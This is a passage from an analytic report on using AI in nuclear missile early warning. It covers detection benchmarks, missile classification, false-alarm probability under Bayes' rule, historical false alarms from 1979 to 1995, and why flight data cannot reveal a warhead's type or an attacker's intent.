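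| Xing and colleagues' model, NUDT-MIRSDT | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| Xing and colleagues' model, TSIRMT | 93% | 59 |
| Xing and colleagues' model, hardest part of TSIRMT | 88% | 112 |
| MSHNet, one of Pang and colleagues' 14 networks, on its own collection | 93% | 12 |
| MSHNet on an unfamiliar collection | 77% | 66 |

Trained models clearly beat the older methods on faint targets. On the satellite images, Huang and colleagues' network found 95% of the targets and produced fewer false pixels than either of the hand-designed methods in the table. Much of the improvement comes from using motion across frames, since no single-frame network in their study found more than 61% of the targets in NUDT-MIRSDT.

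Moving clutter reverses some of this gain. In Xing and colleagues' results, the false area was 57 times as large on TSIRMT as on NUDT-MIRSDT. Using more frames doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a smaller version of the model, they replaced the motion-analysis component with simple averaging over frames. The detection rate fell only from 99.7% to 96.1%, but false pixels rose from 0.5 to 46 per million.

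Networks also miss more targets in unfamiliar images. Using a slightly more generous rule for what counts as a match, Pang and colleagues found that 14 network designs trained on one collection of images detected between 72% and 89% of the targets in a second collection. The same designs detected at least 96% of those targets when trained on images from the second collection. A model that performs well on one satellite's images may therefore perform noticeably worse on another's.

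Published false-alarm rates also depend on how researchers set up the test. Xing and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested the same older network on NUDT-MIRSDT, but Xing's group reported 7.7 false pixels per million and Huang's reported 499. Huang's group left out some simulated sequences and retrained the network, which may explain part of the difference. Because the results differ 65-fold, a warning centre could not use a published false-alarm rate to predict how its own system would perform.

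Even at its lowest false-alarm rate, 0.55 per million, Huang and colleagues' network would produce about 47,500 false pixels a day if it processed a one-megapixel frame every second. Requiring several consistent frames would not cut this number as sharply as in the earlier calculation, because the network has already used several frames and the remaining errors are more likely to be persistent. Waiting for later frames also adds delay. A ten-frame sequence, the length Huang and colleagues used in their comparison, takes nine seconds to collect at one frame per second and 45 seconds at one frame every five seconds.

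However, these tests deliberately use faint targets. An operator who cared only about ICBMs could set the threshold far higher and avoid most of these false detections. The results matter more for detecting small missiles and temporarily dimmed plumes, and for tracking gliders after their engines stop.

### Working out the missile type

Once the software has a track, it can compare the rocket's behaviour with that of known missiles. One clue is the plume's brightness over time, and Forden describes how this changes with height. Low in the atmosphere, unburnt fuel in the exhaust keeps burning in the surrounding air, and brightness peaks at around 20 km. Between roughly 40 and 90 km the plume becomes very dim, because the air has little oxygen and the exhaust is almost at rest relative to it, so a weaker shock wave heats the exhaust. Higher up, the plume brightens again. A rocket that climbs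 faster passes through these stages sooner.

The time between one stage's burn and the next is another clue to a rocket's identity. In the 2006 launch, 28 seconds passed between the first stage shutting down and the second igniting. But these gaps and dim periods can also interrupt tracking of the rocket.

Burn time distinguishes short-range missiles from long-range ones. The engine of a Scud, a common short-range missile, burns for about a minute, while an ICBM burns for several. A rocket still accelerating after two minutes is therefore not a Scud. But even a fast computer can't measure the full length of a burn until the burn ends.

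A fixed-rule program can compare these measurements with a stored profile for each missile. A trained model can instead learn from past launches which combinations of measurements matter. *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (Dichter, 2021) tested a program that finds the past launches most similar to a new one, stretching or compressing time so that burns of different lengths can match. The data came from public webcasts of 122 launches, which gave altitude and speed every second.

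Dichter's program recognised 98.1% of suborbital flights, those that don't reach orbit, after a single observation, and all of them after 20 seconds. Its overall error rate was about 12%, both in identifying the rocket's family and in classifying the flight as suborbital, to low orbit or beyond. Dichter attributed many of the errors to sparse data, since launches on unusual paths had no close match among the other launches.

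The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because only nine of the 122 launches were suborbital and the 100,000 test runs reused those nine many times. An ICBM could also be much harder to distinguish from a satellite launch than a slower civilian suborbital flight is, because it travels at over 7 km a second when its engines stop, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Public research on military missiles often relies on simulations. In a thesis at Auburn University, Eckert (2020) used simulated radar data to compare two kinds of trained model for identifying missile types quickly enough to be useful during an engagement. The results of such work depend on how closely the simulated missiles resemble real ones.

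Counting missiles can be a separate problem, because targets that are close together can merge into one blurred spot in the image. Bouwmans and colleagues explain that separating them requires dedicated methods that estimate how many targets make up the spot.

### Predicting where it will land

The direction of flight narrows down the possible targets early on. Successive three-dimensional positions from a pair of satellites give the missile's speed. The distance it will travel depends mainly on its speed and angle when the engines stop. For the path that gives the greatest range, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation,

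sin(φ/2) = Q / (2 − Q), where Q = v² / (gR)

Here v is the speed at burnout, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), and R is the Earth's radius. The range is φ × R, with the angle φ in radians.

By this formula, a missile needs a speed of about 7.2 km a second to travel 10,000 km. At 6 km a second it would travel only 5,300 km. A missile accelerating at five times the force of gravity gains that extra speed in about 24 seconds, so its potential range nearly doubles in the last part of the burn. A 1% error in the final speed moves the landing point by about 430 km.

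For a missile with a range of 300 km, the same 1% error moves the landing point by only about 6 km. Software can therefore give a small danger area for a short-range missile soon after its engines stop. For an ICBM, it can soon indicate that North America is at risk, but it cannot reliably forecast the target until the burn has ended and it has very precise measurements. The radars then refine that forecast. The calculation follows from Newton's laws, so a trained model can add little once the measurements are good.

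### Assured and unambiguous warning

How much evidence a warning centre should wait for depends on how people will use the warning. SI 534-16 allows faster but less certain reports, called "assured" warnings, for American forces abroad. According to Hayes, these warnings mainly support passive defence, such as taking shelter. The messages must give the estimated time to impact and the area at risk, and crews update them as better data arrives.

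A false report of this kind does limited harm if the crew withdraws it quickly. The unit must immediately send a cancellation message and announce the error on a voice conference. If a fault keeps generating false reports, the unit can shut off its reporting system until someone fixes it. But failing to report a missile that meets the criteria counts as "mission failure". These rules favour a low threshold for reporting, so a program that reports after two or three frames fits them well.

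Strategic warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous because, according to the instruction, "there is little room for error". A president might act on a false warning before anyone could cancel it. It is therefore worth waiting the extra seconds for a longer track or a view from a second satellite, especially since the radar report is still minutes away.

The instruction describes identifying the missile's type correctly as critical because it prompts actions at both the operational and the strategic level. A trained model that identified types faster but made more mistakes could be acceptable for warning troops to take shelter, but dangerous if its output also fed the strategic warning system.

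### Where AI helps most

The strongest reason for optimism about this step is that real launches provide plenty of data. If crews at Buckley work two 12-hour shifts a day, the 6 to 20 missiles they see in a quiet shift add up to between 4,400 and 14,600 a year. Hayes took the per-shift figure from a 2025 video about the base, so it is only a rough guide. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* reports that the Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014. Recent wars have added hundreds of missiles on some days.

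Many of these recordings should also have reliable labels, because governments can often establish afterwards what a rocket was and where it landed. Dichter had 122 launches, and a military developer with access to the archives could have thousands. The public benchmarks may therefore understate what a military system can do.

However, the archive probably contains far more short-range missiles and space launches than ICBMs, and it contains no nuclear attack. Some of its data comes from the retired satellites, whose sensors were less sensitive and revisited each place less often. The next satellite network will view launches from different orbits again. Neural networks performed badly on unfamiliar collections in Pang and colleagues' tests, so developers would need to retrain and retest their models as the satellites change.

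AI does best at finding faint, moving targets against clutter and at recognising familiar rockets from a short stretch of flight. These abilities would help most with missiles aimed at forces abroad, because there are many examples to learn from and a crew can cancel a mistaken report. For ICBMs, fixed rules can already detect the plume and calculate where the missile will land. A trained model would help most there by rejecting glint sooner, which could save part of the 43 seconds in the example above.

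## Judging whether an alarm is real

Even a warning system that detects nearly every attack can produce mostly false alarms. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, but sun glint, equipment faults and harmless rocket launches are common. To judge an alarm, people therefore need to know how often the system raises false ones and how probable an attack was before the alarm sounded (the base rate).

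### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, combines these quantities:

P(attack given alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The detection rate, d, is the chance that the system raises an alarm on a day when an attack happens. The base rate, p, is the chance of an attack on any one day. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that the system raises an alarm on a day without an attack.

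Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and produces one serious false alarm every ten years, so that f is 1 in 3,650. If attacks come once a century on average, p is 1 in 36,500, and the formula gives a 9% chance that an alarm is real. Counting cases gives the same answer. Over 1,000 years, the system would detect nearly all of the ten expected attacks and produce 100 false alarms, so about 10 of the 110 alarms would be real.

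In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1% a day. An alarm from the same sensors and software would then be real about 97% of the time. The table gives this probability for other combinations.

| Chance of an attack | One false alarm a year | One in ten years | One in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 a day | 3% | 27% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 a day | 27% | 78% | 97% |
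| 1 in 100 a day | 78% | 97% | 99.7% |

Better detection alone hardly changes these figures. Raising d from 99% to 100% moves the peacetime figure from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make a difference, AI would have to greatly reduce false alarms. For nine out of ten peacetime alarms to be real, the system could produce a false one only about once in 900 years.

Nobody knows the true base rate. There has been no nuclear missile attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which is consistent with any rate from zero to about one attack every 26 years (at 95% confidence). At that upper limit, the alarm in the example would have a 28% chance of being real. Machine learning can't narrow the range, because it would have to learn from the same record, which contains no attacks. Messmer points out that there is also little data on nuclear crises.

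### Why a false alarm in a crisis is the dangerous one

Officers have good reason to doubt an alarm in a quiet month and are likely to look for a fault before doing anything drastic, but in a crisis the same false alarm looks almost certainly real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on American false alarms in 1979 and 1980, summarises a similar argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that officials might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if those alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

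The figure of 97% also assumes that leaders have estimated the danger correctly. A 1% daily chance is very high. Over 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, it adds up to a 12% chance of an attack. If leaders believe the chance is 1% a day when 1 in 10,000 would be a better estimate, they will be 97% sure of an alarm that deserves only 27%. (Whether even 97% would justify launching depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.)

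False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis. During a regional war, satellites can see hundreds of real launches in a day. Commanders who fear a surprise attack have a reason to accept fainter signals, and the instruction that Hayes analysed already lets units abroad drop their second release step in a crisis. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* warns that attackers could transmit false data to the warning system, or use deepfakes to impersonate superiors in the conferences that assess an alarm. If false alarms rose to one a month, an alarm in the crisis example would be right only 23% of the time, but leaders who still relied on the peacetime false-alarm rate would put the figure at 97%.

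AI could make it easier to count the same evidence twice. A model that combines sensor data with intelligence reports would already account for political tension in its estimate. An officer who trusted the estimate more because of that tension would be counting it twice. In the example, moving from peacetime to the crisis multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 370, from roughly 1 to 10 up to 36 to 1. Counting the tension twice would push the odds past 13,000 to 1. Designers could reduce this risk by making the model report the strength of the sensor evidence separately from its estimate of the political danger.

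### How often the American system raised alarms

The best public evidence on false-alarm rates comes from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the United States used three levels of conference call to assess possible attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes the procedure. Duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference whenever the sensors picked up something that needed evaluating. If the commander of NORAD thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

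Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, published NORAD's counts for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
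| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers evaluated 999 possible threats and took six to the next level, so the people and rules in the warning centres filtered out more than 99% before senior leaders became involved. Much of the routine work was easy. Defense Secretary Brown (1980) told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the Soviet Union made about 50 to 60 test launches a year, which duty officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were generally heading in harmless directions.

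The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributes the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the increase doesn't show that the equipment was getting worse. After 1980, according to Marsh, NORAD would probably stop and look for a fault if the sensor site didn't confirm a report, so a similar error might no longer lead to a threat assessment conference. The zeros after 1980 therefore don't show that the problem had gone away. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (September 1985), testimony from Congress's audit office, found that false events were still occurring despite the repairs.

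Marsh counted the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms, at a rate of one a year. At that rate, the earlier assumption of one serious false alarm every ten years is optimistic, and only about 1% of peacetime alarms would have been real.

Sources differ on which events to count. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980 that Hart and Goldwater leave out. Brown's account to Carter at the time supports the senators, since it mentions only a missile display conference that day. The counts also leave out some computer faults. NORAD told the senators that its equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of such incidents before June 1980.

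No comparable figures for recent years appear to be public, so outsiders can't calculate how much to trust an alarm from the current American system, let alone the Russian or Chinese one.

Hart and Goldwater give the causes of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Two began with real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet test missile, and two with computer failures. The rocket body set off the first conference, on 3 October 1979. A radar on the Pacific coast misidentified it as a missile, and according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, to tell him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. Odom later wrote that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Better classification, such as more reliable matching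 against the catalogue of known satellites and debris, could have prevented this alarm, but it could have done much less about the computer failure five weeks later.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The attack also appeared in several places at once, so it didn't look like a local fault.

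The military reacted quickly. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, senior officers held a threat assessment conference, Minuteman ICBM crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that bomber crews boarded their planes, and that after six minutes satellite data had not confirmed the attack. The radar sites also detected nothing. Wright thinks that low political tension helped, because people were sceptical of the warning from the start.

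NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Press reports blamed someone at NORAD for loading a training tape into the wrong computer. Many later accounts repeat this, but the National Security Archive considers the press account a distortion.

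The alarm may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, writes in a memoir quoted by the archive that Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

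A better classifier would not have caught the error, because the data were already false when they reached the warning computers, and engineers had designed them to look like a Soviet attack. A program that was better at recognising attacks would have reported one with more confidence. To catch the error, the system needed a reliable way to check where the data came from, such as a label on every simulated message or a comparison with what the sensors were detecting.

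NORAD removed the immediate cause by moving its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO. But before the testing site opened, a simulated target was again processed as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), this happened in March 1980, while engineers were running a test at a new radar site that had not yet entered service. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later.

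### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and ICBMs, showed that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number jumped. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's account to Carter, gives the sequence:

- Within two minutes of the first display, which had quickly risen to 200 missiles, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
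- After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles.
- After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. Shortly after the duty officer there convened a conference, it showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed already.
- After 32 minutes, the threat assessment conference ended. By then the Pacific Command had launched its airborne command post.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip, in the equipment that prepared the messages, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. A similar error had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when one command post's display showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000.

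Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. NORAD's own display stayed clear throughout because it received its data by another route, which also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The identification software worked correctly, and NORAD's main computer never indicated an attack. The error entered the messages after that computer had finished processing, so a faster or more accurate classifier there would have made no difference.

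Automation could still have helped elsewhere. A program that compared the missile count in each outgoing message with the main computer's count could have stopped the alarm in well under a second, before anyone started a bomber's engines. Such a check needs only a simple fixed rule, and NORAD later added checks of this kind. Its first attempt, a software patch that engineers installed after 3 June to stop false messages, did not block the fault on 6 June, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

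False alarms can also make a missed attack more likely. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews, who seemed confused even after they had recognised the error, could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Removing obvious errors automatically would therefore spare crews unnecessary alerts and, by keeping their trust in the system, make them less likely to miss a real attack.

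### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. Relations were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. UPI (2019) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received several launch warnings at a facility near Moscow. According to bidt, the alarm had passed the prescribed checks, so the rules required him to forward it as a warning of attack. He judged it false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket plumes.

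Petrov would have had to wait about 20 minutes for Soviet radars to confirm or contradict the satellite warning, because radar could not detect missiles below the horizon.

Of the four false alarms, this one most strongly supports the case for better classification. The sensor measured real light, but the software misclassified it. A program that was better at recognising glint might have rejected the report, and a second satellite with a different view would probably have shown that it was false. However, a trained model would have needed examples of similar glint. The system had been in service for only about a year, so its archive may have contained few from the same combination of season, satellite position and cloud. Pang and colleagues found that neural networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar images, so a network might have failed here too.

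Petrov relied partly on information that a plume detector doesn't use. Messmer recounts that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. By Bayes' rule, a report of five missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack to a fiftieth of their previous value. Even in the crisis example, the probability would fall from 97% to 42%.

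A program could make the same calculation if someone supplied the numbers, but the 1-in-100 figure is a guess about American war plans. An enemy who knew that the defender discounted small attacks could also choose to begin with one. And the same reasoning would have made the 1979 alarm more convincing, because the simulated attack was as large as a real one might be. (How far anyone can count on another officer to judge as Petrov did is a separate problem.)

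### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it climbing over the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might operate. Its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

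The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal that connects Russia's leader to the nuclear command system. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen as planned. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to treating the launch as an attack.

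Petrov's argument about small numbers would have been weaker here. Military planners had long worried that a war could begin with a single missile exploding high above the country to disable radars and communications before the main attack.

The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. A better classifier might have distinguished it from a submarine missile by its acceleration or the timing of its stages, if the training data had included similar research rockets. But the most useful evidence was the Norwegian notice, which a simple database search could have found if officials had entered it. A faster classifier might have made matters worse. The track was most ambiguous in the first minutes, and a program that had to answer in the first few seconds would have had data from only that misleading part of the flight. The alarm ended because the radar kept collecting data until the rocket's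 direction was clear.

### What a second kind of sensor adds

Waiting for both satellites and radar to detect an attack, as dual phenomenology requires, can make an alarm far more reliable. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. A satellite designed to detect hot exhaust would have picked up nothing unusual. The sunlight that misled the Soviet satellites in 1983 produced no radar echo.

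Suppose that satellites and radar each detect 99% of attacks and each produce a serious false alarm once in ten years. If their errors are independent, the chance that both produce one on the same day is

f × f = (1/3,650) × (1/3,650), or about 1 in 13 million.

That is once in 36,500 years. The combined detection rate falls slightly, to 98% (0.99 × 0.99). But a peacetime alarm from both kinds of sensor would be right 99.7% of the time, compared with 9% for an alarm from one.

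Marsh made a similar calculation but required the two false alarms to occur within minutes of each other. Starting from one false alarm a year, she estimated that a double false alarm resembling an ICBM attack, with both alarms within 27 minutes, would occur at most once in about 19,500 years. For a submarine attack, the window is 9 minutes and her figure is about 58,400 years. Like the simpler estimate above, her estimates depend entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

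Gaps in coverage also limit the protection. Hayes reports that the American instruction rates a type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of a threat area. A system could therefore have the top rating and still leave up to a quarter of the area without one of the two kinds of sensor.

### How a shared cause removes the gain

Some faults can produce a false report from both kinds of sensor at once. If c is the daily chance of such a fault, the chance of a double false alarm becomes

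c + (f − c)²

The second term is tiny, so even a small c dominates the result. The table uses the same sensors as before.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that have a shared cause | Average time between double false alarms | Chance that a peacetime alarm from both is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,500 years | 99.7% |
| 1% | About 970 years | 91% |
| 10% | About 100 years | 49% |
| All | 10 years | 9% |

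If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both sensors, false alarms on both sensors at once become nearly 40 times as frequent. If all false alarms have a common cause, the second sensor doesn't help distinguish real alarms from false ones.

In 1979, the command centres appeared to confirm one another because a shared data feed showed them all the same simulated attack. A realistic simulation would include satellite and radar reports that agreed with each other, so a rule requiring agreement on the screen could not have exposed it. People found the error by checking with the sensors themselves. In June 1980, SAC could compare NORAD's messages with data it received directly from the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that, after the false alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to make this comparison under most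 conditions before alerting the bombers. Previously, any indication of an attack had been enough to alert them.

Shared software creates a similar risk. If the satellite and radar programs use the same library to calculate where a missile will land, an error in it could make both predict an impact in North America. Two models can also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

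A fusion model, which combines satellite and radar data into a single answer, raises the most difficult problem. Combining the data can help it recognise a faint target that neither sensor would identify alone. But the model may also learn that a satellite report usually comes before a radar detection, and then accept a weaker radar echo after any satellite report. If this raised the chance of a false radar confirmation after a false satellite alarm from 1 in 3,650 to 1 in 10, a double false alarm would occur about once a century, as in the table's 10% row, without any equipment fault. Operators would see two sensors in agreement, even though the satellite report had influenced how the model interpreted the radar data.

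Developers could keep satellite and radar assessments more independent by training a separate model for each on separate data and sending both answers to the crew without merging them. This would make faint targets somewhat harder to detect. That is acceptable for ICBMs, whose plumes are bright enough for ordinary software to detect, but it may not be for gliders and cruise missiles. Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar separation between people, in which the commander who determines whether the country is under attack is not the one responsible for responding.

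Using separate sensors does not prevent a false alarm when they all detect the same real rocket. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to trigger a threat assessment conference. Satellites and radar could both have reported that missile correctly, as they could the Norwegian rocket. Their agreement would have confirmed that a missile was in flight without showing that it was part of an attack.

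## Working out what the missile carries and why it was fired

When satellites and radar agree, a warning centre can be confident that a missile is in flight. The president also needs to know what it carries, whether someone fired it on purpose, whether more will follow and who gave the order. The centre can answer these questions only in part from flight data.

| What leaders need to know | What flight data can show | What stays open |
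|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or conventional? | The type of missile, if it is a familiar one | Which warhead the crew fitted |
| Deliberate or accidental? | The launch point, the path and any erratic flight | Whether anyone meant to fire it there |
| First shot or whole attack? | The number of missiles now in flight | Launches that haven't happened yet |
| Whose order? | Where the missile came from | Which government fired it, or whether a crew acted alone |

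The right-hand column is the basis of an argument that no classifier can do this part of the job from flight data:

1. Sensors that track a missile measure only physical quantities, mainly its position, speed, heat and radar reflection.
2. Two launches can match in all of these measurements and still differ in warhead, purpose, scale or authority.
3. A classifier that receives the same measurements gives the same answer.

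If all three premises are true, a classifier must sometimes get one of two matching launches wrong, however fast or well trained it is. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows what happens to the estimate:

odds of nuclear, given the data = odds of nuclear before the data × P(data given nuclear) / P(data given conventional)

If the missile flies the same way with either warhead, the fraction equals 1 and the flight data don't change the probability that the warhead is nuclear. Leaders who put that probability at 5% before the launch should still put it at 5% afterwards. A program that reported 1% or 99% would be relying on something other than the flight, such as the share of nuclear warheads among its training examples. No missile fired in war has carried a nuclear warhead, so a model trained on wartime launches could label every missile conventional, which would be correct for every past launch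 but wrong for the first nuclear attack.

### Could a sensor detect the warhead?

A nuclear warhead gives off too little radiation to detect from more than about a hundred metres away, so satellites and warning radars can't use it.

Weight is a more promising clue. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile's last stage weighs 3,000 kg at burnout with a conventional warhead and 2,500 kg with a lighter nuclear one. With the same thrust, the lighter missile would accelerate 20% faster at the end of the burn, and a good tracking system might detect the difference. The defender would need to know both weights, probably from watching earlier tests. The attacker could also hide the difference by adding 500 kg of ballast to the nuclear version, though this would reduce its range.

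Flight data can therefore contain evidence about the payload. But the argument still holds if an attacker can deliberately make the two versions look alike, which is probably possible.

### A missile that takes either warhead

China's DF-26, a road-mobile intermediate-range missile, is the clearest case. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report quoted by the Washington Times describes a hinged payload door through which crews can load either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think the DF-26 has completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role, but they list the number of DF-26s with a nuclear mission as unknown.

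Even if the typing software described earlier correctly identifies a missile as a DF-26, it does not show whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. The target may help. According to the agency, the DF-26 can hit land targets with either warhead but ships only with a conventional one. A missile heading for an aircraft carrier is therefore probably conventional, while one heading for an airbase on Guam could be either.

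The same ambiguity may extend to missiles that can hit the United States. The Pentagon now believes China has a conventional version of the DF-27 that can reach part of the United States. *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026*, a table that accompanies the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, leaves open whether the brigade at Leping in south-eastern China has this missile or the DF-31AG, a nuclear ICBM. An analyst who doesn't know which missile a brigade has can't give a program reliable labels for the brigade's launches.

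*Is It a Nuke?*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Acton 2020), separates mistakes about whether a weapon is nuclear into those made before a launch and those made after it. A mistake after a launch can lead to nuclear escalation only if a state can respond before the incoming weapon explodes, which Acton thought only the United States and Russia could do. His one probable example of a mistake after a launch is Hiroshima, where the Japanese presumably took the American bomber for a conventional one. He worries more about the period before a launch, when a mistaken belief can last for days and leaders have time to act on it.

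The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, disagrees that the ambiguity is dangerous. It argues that dual-capable weapons strengthen deterrence because an attacker can't be sure how many nuclear targets it has to destroy, and that the United States could attack an enemy's dual-capable forces without undue fear of nuclear escalation. The disagreement is over how leaders would react to not knowing. The claimed deterrent benefit depends on the attacker being unable to tell nuclear and conventional versions apart, so it supports the premise that a classifier can't either.

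In the conclusions to the Carnegie Endowment study, Acton suggests that some states may resist giving up such weapons partly because they want to exploit ambiguity for deterrence.

Governments have sometimes dealt with the problem by agreement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, required the dual-capable systems it covered to be distinguishable. Acton proposes that China, Russia and the United States declare which of their missiles and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or both, and discuss any visible differences in private. A state could lie, but an honest declaration would provide information that isn't in the flight data.

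### A single launch from the sea

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile that came down in the Pacific more than 7,200 km away. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which they note can reach Alaska, Guam or Hawaii from waters near China. The launch was a test, but a real attack by one submarine could have begun with the same exhaust plume.

It can also be hard to tell who fired the missile. American and British submarines both carry the Trident II. If one were launched from the middle of the Atlantic, Russian software could identify the type correctly and still be unable to determine which country had launched it. The missile's track also wouldn't show whether a government had ordered the launch.

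The number of missiles in an attack is easier to establish, but only by waiting to see whether more are launched. Software can count the missiles in flight within seconds, but not those that a submarine will fire ten minutes later. This is the strongest part of the argument, because the attacker may not yet have decided whether to fire them, and measuring a missile already in flight can't reveal what the attacker will decide.

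### A test that strays

In December 1984 a Soviet missile, fired as a practice target over the Barents Sea, flew across northern Norway and crashed in Finland. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, and India acknowledged the accident two days later.

A missile that tumbles or breaks up gives a classifier evidence of a fault, but steady flight in the wrong direction does not, because a guidance error and a deliberate choice of target can produce the same path.

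As with the Norwegian rocket, notice of a test helps more than closer analysis of the track. In September 2024 China notified countries including the United States and France before launching a DF-31B ICBM from Hainan Island, but according to Kristensen and colleagues it did not notify Japan or the Philippines. American officers could compare the launch with the announcement, while officers in Tokyo and Manila had to interpret a similar track without notice from Beijing. Even an announced launch needs watching, because an attacker could announce a test as cover.

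### A conventional strike near nuclear forces

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) includes this attack among its examples because the drones reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could rule out a nuclear attack by Ukraine itself. The same strike by the United States would have been much harder to interpret, since a nuclear war might also begin with an attack on bombers.

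The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how often nuclear and conventional forces share a location. Russia keeps dual-capable bombers at the same bases as other aircraft, and some American and Russian ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons. Tracking can predict which base a missile will hit, but not which of the aircraft or submarines there the attacker meant to destroy. (Strikes on warning sensors raise a similar problem.)

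### Inferring intent from other intelligence

The obvious reply is that nobody has to rely on flight data alone. Governments also collect satellite photographs, intercepted messages, records of troop movements and public statements, and AI can search far more of this material than analysts can. This is a broader kind of fusion than merging satellite and radar data, and it usually takes several steps:

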